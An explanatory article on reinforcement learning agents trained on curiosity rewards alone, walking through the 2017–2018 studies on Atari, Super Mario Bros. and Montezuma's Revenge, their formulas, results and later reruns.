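# What reinforcement learning agents do when trained on curiosity alone

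## How an agent can learn with curiosity as its only reward

Curiosity-driven learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program earns reward for encountering things it cannot yet predict. Researchers developed it for tasks where ordinary reward is rare, and they usually combine it with another reward, such as a game score. In 2018, two overlapping groups trained agents on curiosity alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did it in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with a different measure of curiosity. Many of the agents made progress in the games even without the score as a reward. Readers need to know exactly what number the agents were maximising to judge the competing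 explanations for this progress.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. The learner, called the agent, works in time steps. At each step it receives an observation (in a video game, the image on the screen), picks an action (a joystick move) and then receives a reward. The agent chooses actions based on its observations using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The agent isn't told which action would have been right. Barto (2012) stresses in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the reward only scores what the agent did.

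The agent does not simply go after the next reward. It maximises the expected return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value when γ is 0.99, and about 90% when γ is 0.999. γ therefore determines how long a stretch of low reward the agent will accept to reach a larger reward later. Because the return depends on future rewards, the agent has to estimate it, and the learned estimate is called the value function. This speeds up learning considerably, because an action that raises the predicted return can count as a success immediately, before the game ends.

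An agent's experience is mostly divided into episodes. Each episode is one play of the game, from the start until game over or a time limit. Many algorithms count no reward after an episode ends, which can by itself give an agent a reason to stay alive.

All of this works well when reward arrives often, but when reward is rare, trial and error has nothing to learn from. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gives the example of a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. Random movements will never get the baby a sweet. Rewarding it for getting closer doesn't help either, because it will crawl to the foot of the cupboard, reach up, and stay there. Oudeyer calls such a reward deceptive because following it leads away from the solution. The baby does better to forget the sweets and play, discovering along the way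 that it can push chairs and climb on them.

Playing in this sense needs a reward of its own. Researchers distinguish extrinsic reward, which the environment supplies, such as the game score, from intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. Barto warns that this distinction is hard to draw in animals, since even the reward signal for food arises inside the nervous system, and curiosity usually needs some outside object to set it off. The distinction is easier to draw for a game-playing program, because the reward comes either from the game's scoring or from the program's own calculation.

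The learning algorithm works the same way on both kinds of reward, and Barto builds his whole account on this point. Researchers can add the two rewards together at each step, or they can remove the extrinsic one and leave everything else unchanged, which gives a curiosity-only agent. They still record the agent's score to track its performance, but they never give it to the agent as reward. "Curiosity" here is the name of a formula that doesn't presuppose a feeling.

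### Reward for a wrong prediction

The formula in the large-scale study is

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

where x_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action the agent takes, and x_{t+1} is the observation that follows. The function φ, the feature map, turns an observation into a list of numbers. The function f is a neural network, the forward model, which takes the present observation and the action and predicts the list for the next observation. The double bars with the square mean: subtract the two lists entry by entry, square the differences, add them up. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the next screen turns out to be (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A perfect prediction earns nothing.

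Training adjusts the forward model to reduce its prediction error and, at the same time, adjusts the policy to increase that error. The policy therefore leads the agent to situations the model predicts badly. The model then trains on those situations and learns to predict them, so the agent has to go elsewhere to find new errors.

The agent uses a feature map, φ, because predicting a whole screen is hard and mostly pointless. If φ left the screen unchanged, the model would have to predict raw pixels. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will go, so the error stays high, and the agent can collect reward indefinitely by watching something irrelevant to anything it does.

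Another choice for φ is a neural network with fixed random weights. Its advantage is that it encodes a given screen the same way throughout training, but the encoding may leave out important information.

Pathak and colleagues instead learned the features by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive screens. The position of the player's character helps with this task but the leaves don't, so the features tend to keep the character and drop the leaves. Pathak and colleagues hoped that the features would also keep things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. They may not, because the agent's last action can often be guessed without looking at the other vehicle. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible weakness of the method.

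The large-scale study also tested a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a screen into a few numbers and roughly rebuild the screen from them. The study rated all four feature spaces on whether the description of a screen stays the same during training (stable), is small and free of clutter (compact), and holds everything that matters (sufficient).

| Feature space | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
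|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Features from predicting the action | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings come from reasoning about the methods, not from measurement, and no row has three unqualified yeses. Experiments were needed to find out which feature space works best.

### Reward for an unfamiliar screen

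The agents in Montezuma's Revenge ran on another formula, random network distillation, or RND for short:

r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

Here x is a single observation. The target network g has random weights that never change, and the predictor network ĝ trains on the agent's observations to copy g's output. The formula contains no action or next observation because the predictor only copies g's output for the current observation and doesn't forecast the next one. The reward is large when an observation is unlike the earlier ones, because the predictor copies g badly on it, and small when the predictor has trained on many similar observations.

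RND therefore scores how unfamiliar an observation is, while the forward-model formula scores how unpredictable a transition is. The two often go together, but not for repeated coin tosses. After a thousand tosses, both faces of the coin are familiar, so RND gives almost no reward for another toss. The forward-model formula still rewards it because the model cannot predict which face will come next.

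In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test whether copying error falls as inputs become more familiar. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit, varied the number of examples of that other digit, and measured the error on new images of it. The error fell as the number of examples rose. They also raise the objection that the predictor could in principle learn to imitate the target perfectly on every possible input, after which nothing would count as new. With ordinary training methods this did not happen, at least on digits.

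### Why the reward keeps moving

Game rewards don't shrink with repetition, so a key worth 100 points is still worth 100 points the thousandth time the agent collects it. Both curiosity rewards do shrink as the agent collects them. In the words of the large-scale study, "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time", because the network used to compute each reward trains on what the agent has just experienced.

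A small example, invented for illustration, shows what this does to the policy. Say that a row of rooms opens off a corridor, with room 1 nearest the entrance. In each episode the agent walks to one room, looks in, and the episode ends. The prediction error in a room is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/n on the nth. Each extra door the agent has to walk past multiplies the reward by a discount factor of 0.8. A visit to each room is then worth the following, if the agent always takes the best one on offer:

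| Episode | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | Room 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | Room 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | Room 3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.41 | Room 4 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 | Room 1 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 | Room 5 |

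The best choice of room gradually moves down the corridor, with occasional returns to nearer rooms. After ten looks into room 1, an eleventh is worth 0.09, less than the 0.11 for a first look into room 11. If every room gave a fixed reward of 1, the best policy would be to visit room 1 in every episode. The reward includes no bonus for distance or for reaching the far end of the corridor, so the agent goes deeper only because its earlier visits have reduced the reward in the nearer rooms.

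Real agents differ from this one in a couple of ways. The 1/n rule comes from older methods that literally count visits (some use 1/√n, which fades more slowly), and a reward computed with a neural network doesn't fall so regularly. The network also generalises, so a room the agent has never entered gives little reward if it looks just like ten others. More importantly, the table lists the value of room 5 before the agent has been there. A real agent has to reach room 5 by chance before its policy can learn that there is any reward there.

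The changing reward also makes training harder, because the value function's estimate of what room 1 is worth is out of date as soon as it is learned. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues partly addressed this by dividing the rewards by a running estimate of how much the discounted sums of reward vary, which keeps the rewards on a steady scale as the raw errors change. Features that change during training also make the reward drift, and a fixed random network is appealing because it avoids this source of drift.

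### Where the idea came from

The forward-model reward is much older than deep learning. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that receives a reward whenever its model of the world is wrong. As the model improves, the reward disappears, and the controller becomes "bored" (Schmidhuber's word) and moves on to parts of the environment that it still cannot predict.

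He describes this design in order to improve on it, because a controller rewarded for prediction errors will settle on things that stay unpredictable however long it studies them. He instead rewarded the controller for *improvement* in the model's predictions. He reports a test in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly regular, where the model's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than when the controller explored at random. In a later review, Schmidhuber (2010) dates the error-based design to 1990 and the improvement-based one to 1991.

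The forward-model agents of 2017 and 2018 use the earlier design, despite its known flaw, because measuring learning progress was impractical. Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it, and the RND paper also calls such methods hard to scale.

Researchers in evolutionary computing developed a similar method. They breed a population of small neural networks over many generations instead of training one agent, and they normally keep the networks that come closest to a goal. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008 and discussed again in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they keep the networks that behave differently from earlier ones. A network's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. For simulated robots in a maze, "behaviour"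 meant where the robot ended up.

In a maze full of dead ends that lead close to the exit, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40, slightly worse than selecting at random, which succeeded in 4. The result matches Oudeyer's example of the baby at the foot of the cupboard. Novelty search ignored the goal, but Lehman and Stanley chose a measure of novelty related to the task. They measured it by final position, and success also meant reaching a position, so rewarding novelty was bound to spread the search over the maze.

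### Mario and Doom without a score

Pathak and colleagues used the error-based reward with modern neural networks and full game screens, relying on the features learned by predicting the agent's action. Most of their paper concerns mazes with a rare extrinsic reward, but they also trained agents in two games with no extrinsic reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity-only agent in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, on a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. An episode lasted at most 2,100 steps, and reaching the farthest rooms took more than 250 steps even without mistakes. The agent learned to walk down corridors and through many rooms, and it crossed the entire map many times. An agent that picked its actions at random often got stuck against a wall. The paper's maps show a striking contrast between the two agents, but they cover only a few sample runs and do not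 give an average.

In the other game, Super Mario Bros., the agent learned to cross over 30% of the first level. Along the way it learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no reward for doing so. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped it. Clearing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that gets it wrong falls in and dies. The agent therefore never experiences anything beyond the pit, so its policy can't improve toward crossing it. As with the unvisited room 5, the reward depends on new experience and can't help the agent until it has some.

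Pathak and colleagues then moved the agent trained on Level 1 to other levels. On Level 2, which has a dark night-time look, it covered a mean distance of 32 when they ran it unchanged and 466 after further training on curiosity alone. On Level 3, further training reduced the distance from 319 to 97.5. They attribute this drop to a "curiosity blockade". The agent reached a point it could not pass and could already predict everything before it, so its reward fell to almost nothing and its policy gradually got worse. If the reward had been the game's score, the agent would still have been rewarded for the part of the level it could complete.

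This is thin evidence about what curiosity alone produces, since it comes from two games, both made for human players. In Mario, moving right both reveals new things and leads to the end of the level, so an agent might cover a long distance because it explores well or because the game's layout happens to reward curiosity. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this in passing, remarking that game designers deliberately order levels so that people can learn gradually. They suggest that one possible reason the agent learns to dodge enemies is that dying keeps it in a small part of the game, where its curiosity runs out, but they did not test this. The large-scale study adds that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected what an agent can learn just from the signal that a game has ended.

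Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, called the Mario experiments small-scale and wrote that nobody had yet systematically studied learning from intrinsic reward alone. They kept the 2017 formula, trained on Mario for about a hundred times as long, and added the Atari games.

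## The 2018 experiments and their results

### The environments and the training

The 54 environments in the large-scale study were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two tasks with simulated robots, a version of Pong in which the agent controls both paddles, and two 3D mazes, one with a television in it. Burda and colleagues changed few settings between environments. The agents saw only the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and received the last four frames at each step, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

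The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between playing and updating. Usually, 128 copies of the game run in parallel under the current policy for 128 steps each, which gives 16,384 steps of experience. PPO then compares the return that followed each action with the value function's prediction, and makes the action more likely if the return was higher and less likely if it was lower. It also limits how far one update can shift the policy, because a big change based on a small sample can ruin a policy that was working. The forward model trains on the same experience before the next round of play.

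Training on more copies of an environment at once made learning much more stable. Burda and colleagues used 2,048 copies for their largest Mario experiment, but 32 for the robots and the mazes, where they could not run more. Unless they note otherwise, their results are averages of three runs with different random seeds, which is a small number because a single lucky discovery can change the course of a run.

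Burda and colleagues used the game score only to evaluate the agents, and they call it a proxy because a game's points need not reflect how much of the game an agent explores. They also withheld the end-of-episode signal, which can leak information about the score. The agents could still see the score in games that display it. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, explained in its account of the two studies that a change in the displayed score earns curiosity reward if it is hard to predict.

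### Atari scores against random play

Burda and colleagues first compared the four feature spaces on Mario and eight Atari games. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in all of them. The variational autoencoder did fairly well but was somewhat unstable, so they tested only the fixed random network and the features learned by predicting the agent's action on the full set of 48 Atari games. Most of the score curves rose during training, although the reward did not include the score.

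Burda and colleagues compared each curious agent with a random agent. In the main text, they report that agents with action-prediction features collected more points than the random agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features in 70%. In the appendix, they give lower figures, about 71% and 67%, and describe them as holding for the majority of the training process. With 48 games, the difference is only about two games for each type of agent. They don't explain how they arrived at the higher figures. The lower figures are safer to quote because they come with a statement of when they apply.

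The study appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. Burda and colleagues kept the 54 environments and the same conclusions in the abstract of that version but gave no percentages, so the abstract doesn't show which pair of figures to prefer.

Even the lower figures are unlikely to be luck. Two agents playing at random would each score higher in about half of the games, or 24 of 48. The chance of 34 or more heads in 48 coin tosses is about 3 in 1,000, and the chance of 32 or more is about 15 in 1,000. Something in the curiosity reward raised scores across the collection.

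But random play is a weak baseline. Burda and colleagues note in the RND paper that a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge typically needs a few hundred thousand steps to get the first key, and a few million to leave the first room. An agent can do far better than that and still play badly. The percentages also don't reflect the margin, so a game in which the curious agent barely outscored the random one counts as much as a game it learned to play well. Burda and colleagues write only that "in some cases" the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the score itself. Breakout is one of their main examples of success. The agent learned to keep hitting the ball into the wall of bricks, and according to OpenAI it cleared the whole wall after several hours of training.

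In some games the curious agents played about as badly as the random agent, and in a few they did worse. Burda and colleagues give as examples Atlantis, in which the player shoots down ships attacking a city, and Ice Hockey. They describe some of the agents as seeming to minimise the score. They suggest that the game's points may have little to do with exploring the game, or that the agent may have explored inefficiently. An agent that explored inefficiently might only need more training, but exploring better would not raise the score in a game whose points have little to do with exploration. Burda and colleagues don't say which reason applies to Atlantis or to Ice Hockey.

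The choice of feature space made little difference to the scores, with action-prediction features doing better than random features in 55% of the games. This is surprising because a random network has learned nothing about the game. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari screens are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of the important information, and that the forward model is easier to train when the features it predicts stay fixed during training.

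The agents' behavior also varied more than the scores show. OpenAI describes behavior ranging "from seemingly random actions to deliberately interacting with the environment". In Pong, the agents prolonged the rallies instead of trying to win. In Bowling, the curious agent outscored agents trained to maximize the score, probably because of a flashing scoreboard.

### Eleven levels of Mario

Pathak and colleagues' 2017 agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the first level of Super Mario Bros. The 2018 agent, trained with PPO and about a hundred times as much training, passed several levels. Burda and colleagues then trained an agent with random features on 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128. This agent discovered 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, with no reward for any of these things.

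The improvement likely came from the fact that 2,048 copies make 16 times as many attempts to cross a pit between updates as 128 copies, so a rare successful crossing is more likely to appear in the batch. Part of what stopped the 2017 agent was therefore its training rather than its curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues draw the broader lesson that curiosity-only agents will improve as the underlying learning algorithms improve.

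The larger run also used far more experience, because each update drew on 16 times as much play. Burda and colleagues plotted its progress against the number of updates. They explicitly claim only that the agent ends up performing better, not that it learns from less experience.

The game has 32 levels. Burda and colleagues write in one place that the agent discovered 11 of them and in another that it crossed more than 11. These may not mean the same thing, since an agent can reach a level without finishing it. They also don't break the figure down by run, so it's unclear how far a curiosity-only agent usually gets.

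Burda and colleagues also tested whether what an agent learned in one level helped it in another. They trained agents on Level 1-1, continued training them on Level 1-2 or Level 1-3, and compared them with agents that started from scratch on the new level. Curiosity was the only reward throughout.

| Move | What changed | Action-prediction features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1-1 to 1-2 | Enemies, layout and difficulty, but the same daytime colours | Earlier training helped | Earlier training helped |
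| Level 1-1 to 1-3 | A harder level, with night-time colours | Earlier training helped, but less | Earlier training did not help |

This transfer result is the study's main evidence for using learned features rather than random ones. Random features would be enough for an agent that only played the level it trained on. But the evidence is thin because it comes from two pairs of levels in one game, and both the difficulty and the colours changed between the levels in the harder pair. Burda and colleagues call for tests on many more levels.

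These results can't be safely compared level by level with the transfer results from 2017, because the two groups seem to have labelled or chosen the levels differently. Pathak and colleagues described Level 2 as the dark one and found that their agent got worse with further training on Level 3, but in the 2018 study the dark level is Level 1-3.

### A juggler and a walking Ant

Two of the environments come from Roboschool, a simulator for robot control. They are useful because Burda and colleagues had no score to use in one, and the usual score in the other measures the wrong thing.

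For the juggling task, Burda and colleagues changed a Pong environment to have one paddle and two balls. The paddle could move in two dimensions with five settings for each, which gave the agent 25 actions. The researchers counted how often the balls bounced, as a rough measure of how much the agent interacted with them. The agent learned to intercept the balls and strike them when they came within reach. The researchers consider this task harder than the Atari games, whose physics is much simpler.

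The Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints, standing on a track. Normally an agent earns reward for the distance the Ant covers along the track. A curiosity-only agent gets no such reward, so distance is a poor measure of what it has learned. Burda and colleagues report that a "walking like behavior" emerged, and they refer readers to a video.

The juggling result is better supported than the Ant result because it is backed by a count. Burda and colleagues give no such measurement for the Ant, and they don't compare it with an Ant whose joints move at random, which would also move around somewhat. It is fair to conclude that curiosity produced coordinated movement, but the video can't establish how well the Ant walked or how reliably training produced the behaviour.

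### Montezuma's Revenge without the score

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid full of traps, collecting keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning agents had struggled with the game for years. In the RND paper of October 2018, Burda and colleagues first trained agents on only the reward for unfamiliar screens, without the game's score.

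Burda and colleagues compared two ways of adding up future reward. An episodic return stops at game over, so it leaves out anything the agent might discover in the next game. A non-episodic return continues into the next game, so an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to play its way back. The researchers measured the number of rooms found and the average score, and the non-episodic agents did better on both.

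Burda and colleagues also compared discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, a choice that matters when rewards are so far apart. The non-episodic agents with the higher factor found more rooms, and one of their five runs found 21 of the 24. But the researchers later describe the discount factor's effect in this experiment as not significant. The advantage of the non-episodic return is therefore better supported than that of the higher discount factor.

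The count of 21 rooms includes every room the agent entered at least once during a training run. It may have entered them in different games and at different stages of training, and it may never have been able to visit all of them in a single game. The count is a reasonable measure of exploration, but not of how well the final agent plays.

The scores should be read with the same caution. In the non-episodic setting with the higher discount factor, four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700. A best return is the highest score in any single game of a run. At the paper's standard length, a run covers 1.97 billion frames, and no game may last longer than 18,000 frames, so each run includes more than 100,000 games. The human score of 4,753 is an average, so comparing it with 6,700 would greatly overstate the agent's performance.

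Burda and colleagues explain why the agents' returns were "not consistently high". The agent has to pick up a key, which earns points, to get through a door to new rooms, so its score rises at first as it explores. But once it has picked up the same key many times, the curiosity reward for doing so has faded, and the agent no longer has an incentive to pick it up.

Earlier agents are a fairer comparison. Before 2018, the best agent that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state was a 2016 agent rewarded for both score and novelty. It explored 15 rooms and had a best return of 6,600. Without any reward for points, the best curiosity-only run found more than 15 rooms, and four runs slightly exceeded 6,600. The 2016 and 2018 agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curiosity formula.

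Five runs is also a small sample for this game. In later experiments with agents that did receive the score, Burda and colleagues found that the average over five runs differed greatly from the average over ten. They attributed this partly to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right out of the first room, which produce many outliers. The curiosity-only agents faced the same choices. The most dependable claim is the modest one in the paper's introduction, that these agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

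### Results from agents that also received a score

The best-known numbers from the two papers come from agents that received other rewards besides curiosity. In most of the RND paper, agents received both the curiosity reward and the game score. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also ran a small experiment combining the two on five Atari games with rare rewards. They multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.01, added it to the score, and restored the end-of-episode signal. The study's maze results also come from agents rewarded for reaching the goal, but Burda and colleagues released videos of curiosity-only agents in all 54 environments.

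| Result | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| More points than random play in 67% to 75% of 48 Atari games | Curiosity only |
| 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. | Curiosity only |
| 21 rooms in one run of Montezuma's Revenge, and a best return of 6,700 in four of five | Curiosity only |
| Mean return of 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge, and 10,070 with 1,024 parallel copies | Curiosity and score |
| All 24 rooms of the first level and a best return of 17,500, in one run | Curiosity and score |
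| Higher scores than without curiosity in four of five Atari games with rare rewards | Curiosity and score |
| Reaching the far room of a nine-room maze in nearly every episode | Curiosity and a reward at the goal |

The side experiment in the large-scale study is weaker evidence than "four of five" suggests. In the game Venture, for example, the average score rose from 0 to 416, but the standard error was also 416, which is what happens when one of three runs scores points and the other two score zero. Burda and colleagues write in the appendix that they saw no large difference between the settings.

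In Montezuma's Revenge, adding the score as a reward changed the agent's returns more than its exploration. OpenAI reports that each run in its largest experiment with the score found between 20 and 22 rooms. The best curiosity-only run, with far fewer parallel copies, found 21. Curiosity leads the agent to a new room, and the points there keep it returning after the novelty has worn off, so an agent with both rewards can average a high score from the rooms it has discovered.

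Even agents with both rewards rarely finished the level. The final room lies behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four single-use keys, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut to save keys for the last two. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to encourage this, and that the agent found the strategy only occasionally, by chance. They conclude that RND handles short-term choices well, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

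### Reruns by other researchers

Burda and colleagues released the code for the large-scale study and the raw scores behind their comparison of feature spaces. By default, the code trains a curiosity-only agent on Breakout. Repeating the biggest experiments takes a lot of computing, however, and the most detailed independent rerun is much smaller.

In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rebuilt eight kinds of intrinsic reward in one software toolkit. Among other tests, they trained agents on Level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros. without using the score as a reward, running PPO on eight parallel copies of the game. They measured progress by dividing the game's own reward by 3,000, roughly the most an agent can earn in that level. With the forward-model reward and action-prediction features, the agent got through 2% of the level after 1 million steps and 30% after 10 million.

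This closely matches the 2017 result of Pathak and colleagues, whose agent also got a little over 30% of the way. It supports the basic finding that this reward alone makes an agent advance in Mario. It can't confirm or refute the 2018 result of 11 levels, because the amounts of training are so different. The large 2018 run had 2,048 copies playing 128 steps each between updates, or about 262,000 steps, so it would have used up 10 million steps in only 38 rounds of play.

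Another reward in the toolkit did much better on the same level. RIDE, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, rewards the agent for actions that change the features of the screen a lot, but gives less for situations the agent has already met often in the current episode. Yuan and colleagues report in their appendix that RIDE completed 50% of the level after 1 million steps and 100% after 10 million. Their summary table lists 50% for 10 million steps, which looks like a mix-up between the two columns. If the appendix is right, an agent can learn to finish the level without training on the score and with a modest amount of computing, and the 30% result is due more to the particular curiosity formula than to a limit of curiosity in general.

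Yuan and colleagues also trained agents on all the levels of Mario, using a different level in each episode and again not using the score as a reward. Of the rewards used alone, RIDE and E3B, which partly reset in every episode, did best, and combining the two did better still. RND and the forward-model reward also improved when combined with another reward.

The results of the reruns also depended heavily on implementation details. RND earned nothing in Mario unless Yuan and colleagues rescaled the screens using a running average and spread of everything the agent had seen. This is likely because the weights of RND's fixed random network never adapt. If the inputs are on the wrong scale, the network may give almost the same output for every screen, and then no screen looks unfamiliar. OpenAI found something similar in Montezuma's Revenge, where seemingly small details determined whether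 an agent never left the first room or could pass the level. A failed rerun of these experiments would therefore be hard to interpret, since the scaling could be at fault rather than the idea.

Yuan and colleagues tested five Atari games, in which the agents also received the score, and did not repeat the 48-game comparison with random play. They chose Mario for their reward-free tests because exploring well and doing well are closely linked in that game. Their results confirm that curiosity works in Mario, but because they picked the game for this reason, the results can't show how common such games are.

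Later researchers sometimes overstate the Atari results. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which presents a testbed of Game Boy games, cites the large-scale study for the claim that curiosity can "entirely obviate the need for extrinsic rewards" in simpler environments such as Atari. But in a quarter to a third of the Atari games, the curious agents did not beat random play. The paper also says that curiosity alone can't clear Game Boy games, which are much more complex, and uses it only to search for interesting stretches of play.

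## The view that game designers put new things where progress is

Agents that never received the score still raised it in most of the Atari games, which Burda and colleagues did not expect. In the large-scale study, they suggest this happened because game designers use new things to lead players on. A player who gets past one screen usually sees another, so an agent that only seeks novelty takes much the same route as a player who wants to win.

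"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compares game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, who also arrange a space so that visitors move through it in a certain order. The paper conjectures that curiosity and score match "may be because" designers are good at guiding players, and that the two are "perhaps often aligned" in environments made by humans. It cites four works on game design in support of the idea but doesn't test it with an experiment.

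OpenAI makes a similar-sounding remark about points, that the rewards in many games form a curriculum which even simple exploration can follow. A series of small scores can guide an agent that receives the score as reward. A curiosity-only agent doesn't receive the score, so the content itself has to come in a helpful order.

### How a search for novelty can teach a skill

New screens tend to lie behind an obstacle, such as a pit, a guard or a locked door. An agent that starts in front of one earns less reward as the nearby screens become familiar. Its policy still varies its actions, and in one attempt out of many it happens to get past. The forward model has never trained on what lies beyond, so its prediction error rises sharply, and the reward rises with it. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that preceded the rise more likely. After many updates, the agent can cross reliably.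 By then the screens beyond the obstacle are familiar too, and the process starts again at the next one.

The reward formula contains no term for pits or guards. The agent learns to pass them because doing so leads to large prediction errors.

An agent has more reason to try crossing to a new screen once the old screens lose their reward, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attempt takes 50 steps with no reward along the way, and the new screen gives a reward of 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 20 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 12.1, at the start of the attempt. If the agent instead stays where it is and earns a reward of e at each step, those 50 steps are worth about 39.5e. If a failed attempt loses only time, an attempt with success rate p is worthwhile when 12.1p is more than 39.5e.

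| Reward per step near the start (e) | Value of staying for 50 steps | Success rate needed for an attempt to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19.8 | Even certain success isn't enough |
| 0.20 | 7.9 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 3% |

An agent that gets past an obstacle one time in five should stay near the start while the screens there give a curiosity reward of 0.20 per step, and should attempt the crossing once that reward falls to 0.05. The attempt becomes worthwhile because staying is less rewarding, even though the obstacle is as hard as before.

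This only works if the game has the right layout. Random variation in the agent's actions must sometimes get it past the obstacle, which didn't happen for the 2017 Mario agent at its pit. The new things must also be behind the obstacle, not beside it, or the agent can reach them without learning to cross. And the agent must keep needing the skill, because the reward for seeing the second screen fades like any other. The agent keeps crossing the first pit only if that is the way to later screens. A game that gets harder gradually and sends the player back to the beginning after a failure meets all these conditions.

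### Mario, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge

Super Mario Bros. is close to an ideal case. The screen shows a short stretch of the level, new ground appears as Mario runs right, and the screen never scrolls back. OpenAI explains that the agent earns reward for finding new areas because their details are impossible to predict. To reach new areas, the agent has to learn to jump over pits and enemies. It also has a reason to beat bosses, because they guard the way to further levels.

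The agent also found secret rooms, which a player can skip and still finish the game. An agent that seeks new screens has more reason to enter these rooms than one that seeks only to advance, although this agent may have found some of them by accident.

Breakout works differently because the player sees the whole court from the start. Burda and colleagues argue that the novelty comes from the bricks, since the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated the more often the ball strikes them. In the Atari version, the bottom row alone has 18 bricks, which allow 18 patterns with one brick missing, 153 with two and 816 with three. An agent that keeps the ball in play therefore soon reaches patterns it has never seen, and it scores points for each brick it breaks. OpenAI reports spikes in the curiosity reward when a new arrangement of bricks appeared early in training, and again when the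 agent first cleared the level.

It is a stretch to call this a curriculum. Nobody had to plan a sequence of brick patterns. The patterns follow from the rules, because the hit that earns the points also changes the screen for the rest of the round. (The full wall also returns when the agent runs out of lives, which gives it a separate reason to keep the ball in play.)

In Montezuma's Revenge, the designers gave points for things an explorer needs anyway, such as the keys to doors that lead to new rooms. A curiosity-only agent learns to fetch a key to reach the new room, and it earns points as a side effect.

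In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues plot the curiosity reward over one game, in which an agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The largest peak came when it picked up the torch. Of the other labeled peaks, eight came at narrow escapes from enemies and three at difficult obstacles, but some came when the agent lost a life, so the curiosity reward can be high for failure as well as success. The game's layout matters because the return also counts later rewards, and there is often another room to see beyond an enemy.

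### A game that pays for repetition

A designer could easily invent a game in which curiosity doesn't lead to a high score. Suppose a controller has six buttons. One rings a bell, which flashes on the screen and earns 10 points every time. The other five move the player through a large maze of painted rooms, which earn nothing. The screen doesn't show the score.

A random agent rings the bell on about one step in six and collects about 10,000 points over 6,000 steps. An agent rewarded with the score learns to ring the bell on every step and collects 60,000. A curiosity-only agent rings the bell until its model can predict the flash, perhaps 20 times, and then spends the rest of the game in the maze. It explores the game better than the other two but finishes with the lowest score, a few hundred points.

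Now suppose the designer moves the points, so that the bell earns nothing and each new room earns 10. The curiosity-only agent would play exactly as before, because it neither receives the points nor sees them, but it would probably beat the random agent easily. So whether an agent's behaviour looks like skill or failure can depend on where the designer put the points.

In real games that hide the score, researchers could rescore recordings of a curiosity-only agent under other rules without any further training. If the agent did well only under the designer's rules, its success would depend on where the designer had put the points. Success under most sensible rules would mean that the choice of rules mattered much less.

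### What the game-design literature supports

The conjecture holds only if designers try to make players curious and place the things that arouse curiosity on the way to the goal. The works Burda and colleagues cite are good evidence that designers try to make players curious, but they offer much less evidence about where designers put new things.

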